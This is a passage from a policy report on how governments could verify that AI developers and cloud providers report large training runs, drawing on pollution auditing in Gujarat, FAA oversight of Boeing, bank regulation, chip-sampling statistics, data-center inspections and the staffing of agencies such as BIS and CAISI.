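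In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so auditors no longer had to please a plant to be hired. Engineering colleges that never audited plants of this class themselves repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

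Late in the second year, the researchers had the same colleges recheck some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Plants complying as cheaply as possible wouldn't explain this difference, because the colleges would also have found them just under the limit.

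Across all the pollutants, the new system cut the share of readings falsely reported as compliant from about 29% to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The problem was therefore the incentives the old system gave auditors, and replacing dishonest firms with honest ones would probably not have solved it for long.

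Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or by 0.11 to 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of a few extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because honest reports changed what plants did only where the state was likely to act on them. The board threatened to close, or cut off power to, fewer than one in ten plants that were less than 50% over the limit, but more than 70% of those at over ten times the limit.

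The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. About 30% of plants submitted no audit under either system, so better auditing didn't solve the problem of plants avoiding audits. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

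The board approved similar rules for the whole state in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. The rules included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors.

An authority cannot assign cloud providers to developers at random, because developers have to use the providers that have the chips. But it could randomly choose who examines a provider's records and pay that examiner from a levy on all providers. It could copy back-checks more directly. A 90-day run gives an examiner time to visit while the chips are still working and compare the provider's count with fresh measurements. After the run, the examiner would have only records, which a dishonest provider may have altered.

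Rechecking 20% of reports would probably be too little for cloud providers, though. In Gujarat, if an auditor falsified ten reports and each had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the colleges had an 89% chance of rechecking at least one. A cloud provider protecting its most valuable customer might need to falsify only one report, which would have a 20% chance of a recheck. Since there are few very large customers, an authority could recheck every report on them and a random sample of the rest.

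### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has gone further than either of these regulators by letting manufacturers act in its name. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, a unit inside Boeing can approve parts of a new design and certify that finished aircraft are safe to operate. Boeing employs the unit's members, though they represent the FAA. Like an AI developer's internal computing division, the unit is part of the company it checks.

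By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans that contained the flight-control software MCAS (Fierce Electronics, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

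Investigators found failures at both Boeing and the FAA. The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS (Claims Journal, 2020). In a 2021 audit, the inspector general's office found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence (DOT OIG, 2021). The FAA engineers who oversaw Boeing struggled to combine that task with their own certification work.

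Because the FAA had not understood what the software could do, it could not easily decide whether to delegate the work or notice what Boeing had left out. Regulators could have the same problem with a cloud provider's workload classifier. If they cannot judge whether it recognizes reinforcement learning, for example, they cannot tell whether a year without alarms means that customers obeyed the rule.

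### What the FAA took back

In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. An airworthiness certificate, the last step before delivery, confirms that a particular aircraft is safe to operate. The decision about MCAS came years earlier, when the FAA approved the 737 MAX's design. A December 2020 law changed the design approval stage, in part by limiting the FAA's power to delegate work on critical new design features before checking the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react.

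The FAA took back the job of issuing certificates for all new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, but this did not guarantee that they were safe. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing had not replaced the bolts that held it. The plane had passed the FAA's check, but by the time of a final inspection, the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts were missing, so an inspector was unlikely to notice. An official who arrives at a data center after a training run has finished could have the same difficulty.

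After the blowout, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. DOT OIG (2024) then audited how the FAA handled production problems at Boeing and claims that managers had put undue pressure on staff. It called the agency's efforts "not effective", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), partly because the FAA did not use data to decide what to audit. Direct inspection needed good information and planning as much as it needed staff.

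The inspector general also told the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria that Boeing would have to meet before it got any delegated authority back. The FAA promised to do this by 30 September 2025, according to a letter published that year by the Senate Commerce Committee. The letter also cited continuing reports of undue pressure on the unit's members. In May, the FAA nevertheless renewed the unit's authorization for three years. It began letting Boeing certify some aircraft again on 29 September, the day before that deadline.

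At first, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. FAA (2025) explained that this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends and check whether employees could report problems without fear. In July 2026, the agency let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. According to FAA (2026), eight months of data had shown comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued them.

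Alternating weeks was a clever test because both sets of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factories at about the same time. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient, they should have recorded fewer faults. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA would compare the results, so the test is better evidence of how its staff behave when watched than of how they will behave in five years. The FAA's announcement also gave no figures. In a stricter test, FAA inspectors would have quietly repeated some of Boeing's checks, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

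### How the cases compare

The arrangements differed in who controlled the private firm's income, how often anyone repeated its work, and whether the state could have done the work itself.

| Arrangement | Who chose and paid the checker? | Did the state recheck the work? | Did the state keep the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | The customer chooses the bank and pays it | Examiners review banks' systems, but TD's gap lasted more than six years | Yes, for investigating crimes, but not for reading millions of reports |
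| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Hardly ever | Partly: the board had its own inspectors |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers assigned auditors and paid them from a central fund | Colleges repeated 20% of readings | Partly: it borrowed the colleges' skill |
| Boeing, design of the 737 MAX | Boeing | Too little to understand MCAS | Not enough |
| Boeing, certificates since September 2025 | Boeing | The FAA compared results for eight months and continues to audit | Yes, after years of issuing certificates itself |

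The two Boeing rows show why the state should keep the skill itself. The FAA could take back the job of issuing final certificates because it had inspectors who knew how to examine a finished aircraft. It could not have taken over all of Boeing's design work as quickly. An authority that has never counted the operations in a training run or tested a classifier could not realistically dismiss a provider that did these things badly.

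In Gujarat, by contrast, the state had some expertise, but the audits were worthless while plants controlled the auditors' income and nobody rechecked the auditors' samples. Paying auditors independently and rechecking their samples seem to matter at least as much as expertise when the measurement is simple. That may hold for adding up chip-hours, which is fairly simple, but not necessarily for the harder task of identifying what the chips were doing.

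### Could governments regulate clouds like banks?

The technology blog Interconnected argued for enforcing AI compute rules through cloud providers in 2023, as the White House was preparing Executive Order 14110. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, but only a handful of cloud companies matter for AI. Those companies already serve banks, so they know how to satisfy auditors and regulators.

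The small number of customers is an even bigger advantage than the small number of companies. Banks have millions of customers who mostly do ordinary things, so they send investigators more reports than investigators can handle. So few customers come near a threshold of 10^26 operations that officials could follow up every report.

A large AI developer can have more power over its cloud provider than a bank customer usually has over a bank. A bank can close a suspicious account and hardly notice the loss, so a large fine outweighs anything the customer might pay. A cloud provider may get a tenth of its revenue from one developer and also own part of that developer. Bank regulation was not designed for customers this important to the firm, and the TD case suggests it can fail even when the bank doesn't depend on them.

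Technical records are in some ways better evidence than financial ones, because the number of chips limits how much computing anyone could have done. But a payment between two banks leaves a record at both, so if one bank hides it, investigators may still find it at the other. For a training run on one provider's chips, the authority has no second record unless it gets one from the developer or collects data on power use and chip deliveries.

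Bank records are also better evidence of purpose because they show who paid whom. A payment to a known criminal is suspicious in itself, whereas a large bill for chips is not. Interconnected argues that the customer's identity should matter more than the amount of compute, since a regulator would want to know if a terrorist group or blacklisted company rented even a few chips. This makes sense for export controls, but it does not help enforce the rule in the running example, where a known and lawful company fails to report a run.

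The cash report, with a threshold that the authority reviews regularly, is the part of bank regulation that would transfer best to such a rule. Like the capacity trigger described earlier, it would not require providers to guess which customers were guilty. The authority could check the reports against the number of chips the provider owns. It would have to find out for itself what the reported customers were doing, using investigators who understand AI training as well as financial investigators understand money.

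## What can state inspectors establish at a data center or a developer?

Inspectors can find out with some certainty which chips a data center contains, but proving what the chips have computed is much harder. Their main advantage over cloud providers is that they can also examine in-house compute, question a developer's staff and read its documents. Suppose a developer owns a data center with 100,000 H100s and tells the authority that it used them only to answer users' questions for the past 90 days. In fact, it used 46,000 of them for the unreported run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the running example.

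Most proposals for catching such a developer come from researchers thinking about treaties between rival states. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey of ten methods, including inspections, satellite images and customs data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into testing four claims: that the developer described its declared computing accurately, that this computing obeyed the rule, that the declared chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that no large group of undeclared chips exists. A developer that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so its chance of being caught depends largely on the weakest of these tests.

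### Declaring the site

An inspection begins with a declaration in which the owner states where the data center is, how many chips of each type it has, and what it uses them for. The declaration doesn't prove any of this, but it gives inspectors specific claims to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a central registry of chips and their locations, which owners would have to update whenever they sold chips.

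Inspectors can compare a data center with its building plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this at nuclear sites, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same to look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. This works best during construction, before walls and floors cover the wiring and pipes. In a finished building, inspectors can still walk through and measure the rooms, but they are more likely to miss something.

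### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine all 100,000 chips. They can take a random sample from the declared list, go to where each chip should be, and check its serial number and type. If a share f of the chips is missing or replaced, each check has a chance of 1 − f of finding nothing wrong. The chance that n checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − f)^n. For the inspectors to have a chance P of finding at least one missing or replaced chip, they need:

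n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

For a 95% chance of detection, the formula gives these numbers, rounded up:

| Share missing or replaced | Checks needed | Chips this share represents at a site with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage shortfall barely depends on the size of the site. Inspectors need about 299 checks to detect a 1% shortfall whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million, though slightly fewer at small sites because they never check the same chip twice. But at a site with a million chips, a 1% shortfall is 10,000 chips. To detect the loss of 1,000 chips, inspectors need 29 checks at a site with 10,000, 299 at a site with 100,000, and 2,995 at a site with a million.

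How many missing chips matter depends on the rule. At 34% utilization, 1,000 missing H100s would take more than nine years to perform 10^26 operations, so 299 clean checks are more than enough for the running example at this one site. The 5,000 chips that 59 checks might miss would take almost two years. However, a developer that diverted 5,000 chips from each of eight sites would have 40,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 90 days. If the threshold were 10^24 operations, 1,000 chips would reach it in five weeks.

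The formula works only if every chip has the same chance of selection and the operator cannot predict the choice. An operator that knew which racks the inspectors would visit could fill them with the right chips. Checking whole racks saves time but makes inspectors less likely to detect missing chips. Suppose each rack holds 32 chips and the operator has emptied 1% of the racks. Inspectors who check every chip in ten random racks make 320 checks but have only a 10% chance of finding an empty rack. They would have a 95% chance of finding a missing chip if they instead checked 299 chips chosen individually at random from the whole list.

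The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize a replaced chip when they see one. If forged serial numbers fool them half the time, they need 598 checks instead of 299 to detect that 1% of the chips have been replaced. This is why Baker and colleagues want chips to have identifiers that are hard to fake.

Even a perfect sample from the declared list cannot reveal chips the owner left off it, so inspectors have to search the building for those. In this example, the developer declared all its chips and kept them in place, so inspectors would find the count correct and miss the breach.

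### Seals and cameras

A chip count is accurate only on the day of the visit. The operator could borrow chips from another site for the inspection and return them the next day. To detect this, inspectors could visit both sites at once or leave seals and cameras behind. Wasil and colleagues note that IAEA inspectors already use uniquely identifiable seals that show whether anyone has opened a container of nuclear material. An unbroken seal on a server cabinet would show that nobody had opened the cabinet since the last visit.

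Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors point their own cameras at the chips inside the data center and monitor the entrances where equipment comes and goes. Data centers already have fences and cameras, so the main change would be to give the authority control of some cameras or access to the recordings. The cameras could also show whether anyone had changed the network cables between chips.

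Inspectors can use seals and cameras to establish that chips haven't been moved, but a sealed server can still train a model. They can easily rule out training only on chips that are switched off, because those cannot compute anything. Scher and Thiergart mention shutting chips down as an option in an emergency or during a transition, but don't recommend it more generally because the chips may be doing valuable work.

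### Comparing records of use with power and network data

To find out how the chips were used, inspectors can start by adding up the chip-hours in the developer's own records, as they would for a cloud provider. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 82 million chip-hours at 34% utilization, or 28 million at the chips' theoretical 16-bit peak. The developer therefore has to account for at least 188 million (87%) of the 216 million chip-hours available over the 90 days before inspectors can rule out such a run from the totals alone. If it accounts for only 150 million, the remaining 66 million would be enough for the run at 43% utilization, which is not far above the 34% assumed here.

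The records may be false, so inspectors must check them against other evidence. Power readings are good for detecting chips falsely reported as idle. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 46,000 training chips would draw almost 70 megawatts, far more than if they were idle. But this developer says its chips were answering questions, which also takes a lot of power, so the total is little evidence that they were used for training.

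Power readings are also imprecise. Baker and colleagues expect methods that observe chips from outside to suit rules under which a small undeclared share of computing would do little harm. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors can estimate a site's computing to within 10%. At the developer's site, that error could hide 10,000 chips, too few for the secret run. At Amazon's Indiana campus, which has the computing power of 470,000 H100s, it could hide 47,000, just enough for the entire run.

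Network data would be more revealing in this case. Inspectors could install devices that record a random sample of the traffic between machines. If 46,000 chips were exchanging updates with one another for weeks, that would contradict the developer's claim that it was using them to answer questions. According to Baker and colleagues, though, recording all traffic between chips would require changes to the hardware around them. Devices farther away would record only part of this traffic, and inspectors could not use encrypted traffic unless the developer shared the key.

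The strongest test of the records is to repeat some of the work. The developer would hand over stored questions and answers, and the inspectors would run a random sample through the declared model on chips they trust. If the answers roughly match, the developer probably did the work it claims. In the example, 46% of the chip-hours went into training, so an operator hiding the training would have to invent about 46% of the records. If inspectors could always recognize an invented record, five random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An operator could try to pass the test by copying real answers many times, so inspectors would also need to look for duplicates.

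The same method works for training. Inspectors choose random stretches between saved copies of a model, repeat the training, and compare the results. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer may be able to fake results it never computed, and that researchers still need better tests to detect this. Repeating work also requires access to the developer's code and models, the information it most wants to protect.

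Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways to reduce that access. In one, an inspector reads the code once while measuring the chips' power use, to confirm that they are answering questions. Afterward the inspector looks only for departures from that pattern of power use, as Kimpson's monitor did. In the other, the operator divides the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow ones between them. Each group can still answer text questions, but the groups cannot exchange updates fast enough to train a large model together.

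Inspectors can verify that connections are slow by checking cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. Slow connections do not suit a data center that is allowed to do large training runs, and they may also prevent harmless work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video. Developers might find ways to train with much less communication. But where an operator claims to use a site only to answer questions, slow connections are one of the few methods that would prevent the breach in the example instead of detecting it afterward.

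### Questioning staff and examining models

A large training run is hard to hide from the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini. Inspectors could interview engineers separately about the same events and look for contradictions. For example, they could ask who used a particular group of chips in March and compare the answers with work schedules.

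Interviews produce leads more often than proof. Engineers might misremember, agree on a story beforehand, or know nothing because the developer kept the project small. There may also be fewer possible witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence, to help them notice false statements. They also propose regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that an employer cannot simply block the channel for reporting a violation.

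At the developer's offices, inspectors could review code, training records and safety tests, as Wasil and colleagues describe. For the running example, the most useful evidence would be the finished model and the record of its training data. For a model that uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every piece of text, a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

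Tokens are the short pieces of text on which the model trains. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. Inspectors can count the parameters in the model's files, but they get the number of tokens from the developer's records. If the developer claimed to have used only 10 trillion tokens, the estimate would fall to 6 × 10^25, below the threshold. The training compute would remain uncertain until inspectors tested those records.

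Inspectors also have to find the model. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer can quickly change or hide software, or do the work in an organization that has never registered as an AI developer. The developer may also show inspectors a different model from the one it uses. Confidential computing, described earlier, could help by proving that the tested and deployed models are the same. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, but they expect current versions of the technology to be vulnerable to hacking. Testing how a model behaves also would not show how much compute its developer had used.

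### Searching for undeclared sites

All of these steps require inspectors to know where to go. To find undeclared data centers, an authority can use satellite images, electricity data, customs records, financial records and informants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses two cases to test what images can add.

In October 2024, the company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, it said the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and images from May and June show what look like concrete slabs on top of them. The metal supports do not appear close to complete until August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but its opening date also slipped. It first promised the data center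 would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later said the initial phase would finish in December 2026.

The other case is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. An outside observer found a likely breach by counting turbines, much as an inspector would.

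Images were less useful for estimating how much electricity Colossus used. Epoch AI estimated 200 to 500 megawatts from the visible cooling equipment, while the published figure was 300. Colossus has about 200,000 chips, so 300 megawatts is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 200 to 500 megawatts could power about 133,000 to 333,000 chips, so an observer could not tell from the estimate whether 46,000 extra chips were inside.

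Both sites were already public knowledge, so the cases are better evidence that satellites can check a declaration than that they can find a secret site. The Federation considers the images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. It studied sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones can sit in ordinary commercial buildings. A site with 38,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, would need about 57 megawatts. If the chips were divided equally between two buildings, each building would need about half that, well below the range the Federation studied.

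Infrared images might reveal a data center that looks like a warehouse by detecting its heat. Wasil and colleagues consider this method promising, though an operator could put the data center underground or release its heat into a large body of water. Unexplained electricity demand is another clue, but the operator could disguise the site as a factory or build it inside a power plant. Wasil and colleagues describe using energy data this way as plausible but unproven.

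Officials can compare customs records with the number of chips in a country's declared data centers. If the country has imported 90,000 advanced chips but those data centers hold 50,000, officials have 40,000 to look for. The comparison doesn't show where those chips are, and customs records leave out chips made within the country and older chips that have been there for years. Malaysia's plan to have data centers disclose their imports would help with part of this comparison.

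Scher and Thiergart conclude that an authority should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centers, most of which probably contain none of these chips. Searching for data centers might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Tracking new chips would not cover the millions already in use, which inspectors would have to locate through declarations, sales records and intelligence.

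Inspections will often be weakest at finding undeclared sites. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a secret run at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared site, a developer that wants to hide a run and has enough spare chips would build an undeclared site. More checks at the declared site would do almost nothing to deter it.

### A visit or a permanent presence

A cloud provider's systems record its customers' use every hour, while an inspector sees the data center only on the day of the visit. The secret run in the example lasts 90 days, so a single visit on a random day of the year has about a 25% chance of falling during the run. With four independent random visits, the chance that at least one does is 68%. If inspectors come on a fixed schedule, the developer can pause the run before each visit. Seals and records only partly cover the time between visits.

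Inspectors could instead stay on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. The draft is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites.

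At 34% utilization, 16 H100s would need almost six years to perform 10^24 operations, but only about three weeks to perform 10^22. The limit would therefore work much better for the ban than for the approval rule. It would also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years.

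Their draft therefore combines on-site inspectors, restrictions on research, and short-notice inspections when one party suspects another. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this. For a reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the authority could station inspectors at only the few sites large enough to matter and visit the others at random.

### Secrecy, security and disruption

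Developers have good reasons to fear inspectors. A copied model could save a rival billions of dollars, and a foreign government could use inspections for spying. Inspectors might also learn unpublished training methods or see users' private data. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting inspectors' access so that they get enough information to rule out a forbidden run but not enough to see exactly what the chips were doing. This is easy for a chip count, because staff can cover the screens and escort inspectors to the selected racks without showing them any code.

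Testing the developer's records is harder because someone has to process the secret data. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" that neither side fully controls. The authority supplies and operates the computers, while the developer guards the building and checks everything that leaves it. The computers run the tests and release only short results, such as a yes or no.

That arrangement would protect a developer's models better than its training methods. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 125 bytes of information, so an inspector could not use them to carry out a trillion-parameter model, which takes up about a trillion bytes at one byte per parameter. But a person can describe a clever training method in a few sentences, and an inspector who had seen it could remember it. Automatic tests reduce this risk because nobody has to read the code, but they cannot follow up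 an odd result as a human investigator would.

Monitoring equipment could become a tool for theft or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices that have no internet connection and whose design both sides have examined. The developer could take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they match the design. These precautions would take a lot of work if every chip had its own sensor, since manufacturers ship millions of chips a year. One sensor per rack would be easier to vet but less precise.

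Counting chips would probably cause little disruption if inspectors checked a small random sample. If each of 299 checks took an eight-chip server out of use for an hour, the lost computing would be worth about $12,000 at $5 per chip-hour. If the checks stopped an entire training run on 38,000 chips for an hour, the loss would be $190,000. Inspectors should therefore wait for planned maintenance or check spare machines first, unless the delay would help the developer hide something.

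Political objections are harder to meet with a technical fix. A foreign government can refuse or delay entry, and national law determines what inspectors may demand from a company at home. Delay matters more for logs than for chips, because a developer could delete a log in seconds but would need much longer to move 46,000 chips. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspections could give governments too much information and power. They propose limiting checks to operations that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt most companies and researchers.

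### How ready are the methods?

An authority could begin counting chips long before it could reliably verify what they had done. The studies assess the main methods as follows:

| Method | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their locations | Ready in under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Counting and identifying chips | Ready in under a year (Scher and Thiergart); the expertise exists, but authorities must decide what standards to require (Wasil and colleagues) |
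| Monitoring what enters and leaves a site | Ready in under two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Equipment that shows tampering | Ready in one to five years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Usable with little preparation, but of uncertain effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |
| Sensors and network devices that verify use | Probably possible to evade until research makes substantial progress (Baker and colleagues) |

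These are researchers' judgments, not results from trials at working data centers. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful partly because inspectors with enough physical access could often do without technology that does not exist yet. The inspectors would, however, have to spend more time on site and see more of what the developer wants to keep secret.

The assessments may be too pessimistic for a national authority inspecting companies on its own territory. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent that can spend billions of dollars on evasion, and Baker and colleagues consider cases where a government, its chip makers and its cloud providers work together to deceive the inspectors. Few companies could organize anything similar, and their employees could report them to the authorities without betraying their country. But the largest developers have some of a state's advantages. Google, for example,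 designs its own AI chips, so inspectors there could not simply trust what the chips' built-in software reports.

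## What would direct inspection cost, and could a state staff it?

Inspecting the largest AI data centers would cost a government a few hundred million dollars a year, a small fraction of what companies spend building them. Finding the inspectors would be harder. Stationing four at each of 100 sites would take more people than BIS's whole enforcement unit has, and some of them would have to understand AI training about as well as the engineers they question.

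### What BIS can do now

BIS is the closest thing the United States has to a compute inspectorate, because its officials already visit foreign buyers of chips. In July 2026 the head of BIS told a House committee that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, $122 million for the fiscal year and 25 officials stationed abroad (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The unit also pursues people who smuggle firearms, aircraft parts and machine tools, so AI chips get only part of its time.

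The unit is growing, though more slowly than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted. It had 247 positions in 2024, and BIS asked for 473 in its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). For fiscal year 2027, Kessler asked for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials abroad. The request includes 290 more agents within the United States, according to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

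In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, and the enforcement unit inside BIS gained positions over roughly the same period. Warren also wrote that BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Most of that increase had happened by 2024, when the average was 60 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. A data center operator applying for a license under the new remote access rule would still join a slow queue.

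BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. Its export control officers, whom it posts to embassies and consulates, made about 88% of these visits. BIS had 12 of these officers in mid-2025, so each averaged about 135 visits a year, or between two and three a week. At that pace an officer can confirm that a company exists and has the goods, but can hardly reconstruct 90 days of computing. The officers were based in ten cities. These included Singapore, but none were in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, the other four countries that the remote access rule singles out.

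Adding officers wouldn't by itself improve the choice of where to send them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS selected shipments for checks related to Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023. Staff searched millions of shipping records by hand, using spreadsheets. One employee looked back 12 months and another five years, and none had carried out a risk assessment. Of 676 checks, 544 found nothing wrong and 38 found signs of a violation. Officers couldn't complete the other 94 (14%), for example because the company refused to cooperate or couldn't be found.

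Cases also move slowly. The auditors counted 290 cases that BIS had opened about exports to the two countries, of which it had closed seven. An investigation generally takes four to five years, so a company that hid a training run in 2026 might not face a fine until 2031. BIS told Congress in 2025 that its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each (26 elsewhere in the same document, plus 19 leads), compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work.

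### The AI institutes

The governments' AI specialists mostly work in small institutes that test finished models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The U.S. government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts CAISI's base budget at $11 million and the request for 2027 at $28 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that CAISI would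 need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, which does not include inspecting data centers.

Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That would put the institute's funding at roughly $60 million to $90 million, depending on which CAISI figure Transformer used. The European Commission announced in May 2024 that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff, but they would include lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists. The office also promotes AI research and startups.

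Neither institute has the powers of an inspectorate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Transformer reports that the British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers. Their staff could advise inspectors on which records to request or whether an engineer's explanation makes sense, but moving them into inspection full-time would leave nobody to test the models.

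### How many sites and developers?

The number of sites to inspect depends mostly on how small a cluster the rule has to cover. The United States has no public register of AI data centers, but Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used computing power equal to 6.13 million H100s in December 2025. If every site had exactly the 38,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, that computing power would fill 161 sites.

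They probably use fewer, because the largest sites, such as Amazon's Indiana campus, are much bigger. But the estimate leaves out every other company with a large cluster, and developers keep adding chips. For a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations, 100 sites is a reasonable planning figure, though not an actual count. The sites are also in several countries, so one government's inspectors would need another's consent to enter some of them.

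A lower threshold could mean far more sites to inspect. About 380 H100s are enough to reach 10^24 operations, and 6.13 million chips would fill more than 16,000 clusters of that size. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by limiting clusters outside monitored sites to 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025). Owners would have to move their chips into a limited number of buildings, so the inspectorate could be smaller. This would save the authority money but cost the owners a lot.

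The number of developers is less of a problem. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen in 2023, and even if there are now 20, an authority could give each one a small permanent team.

### Nuclear plants and slaughterhouses

Governments already station inspectors inside private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long kept at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant, which requires more than 100 people for about 55 sites. The inspectors have offices at the plant and can go where they like without warning. Specialists from regional offices make additional visits.

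Plant owners pay for nearly all of the NRC's work. In fiscal year 2025 it charged them about $318 an hour for inspections and licensing, plus a yearly fee of roughly $5 million per reactor. An inspector who bills 1,500 hours a year costs the owner about $477,000. Because the NRC sets the fees and decides whom to send, a plant can't use its payments to get a gentler inspector, the way plants in Gujarat could with their auditors.

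The NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site and forbids them to own shares in the companies it regulates, to stop them from growing too close to a plant. These precautions don't protect against pressure on the agency itself. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Resident inspectors had been on site throughout. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an examination by the end of 2001 but let the owner wait until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare the company money.

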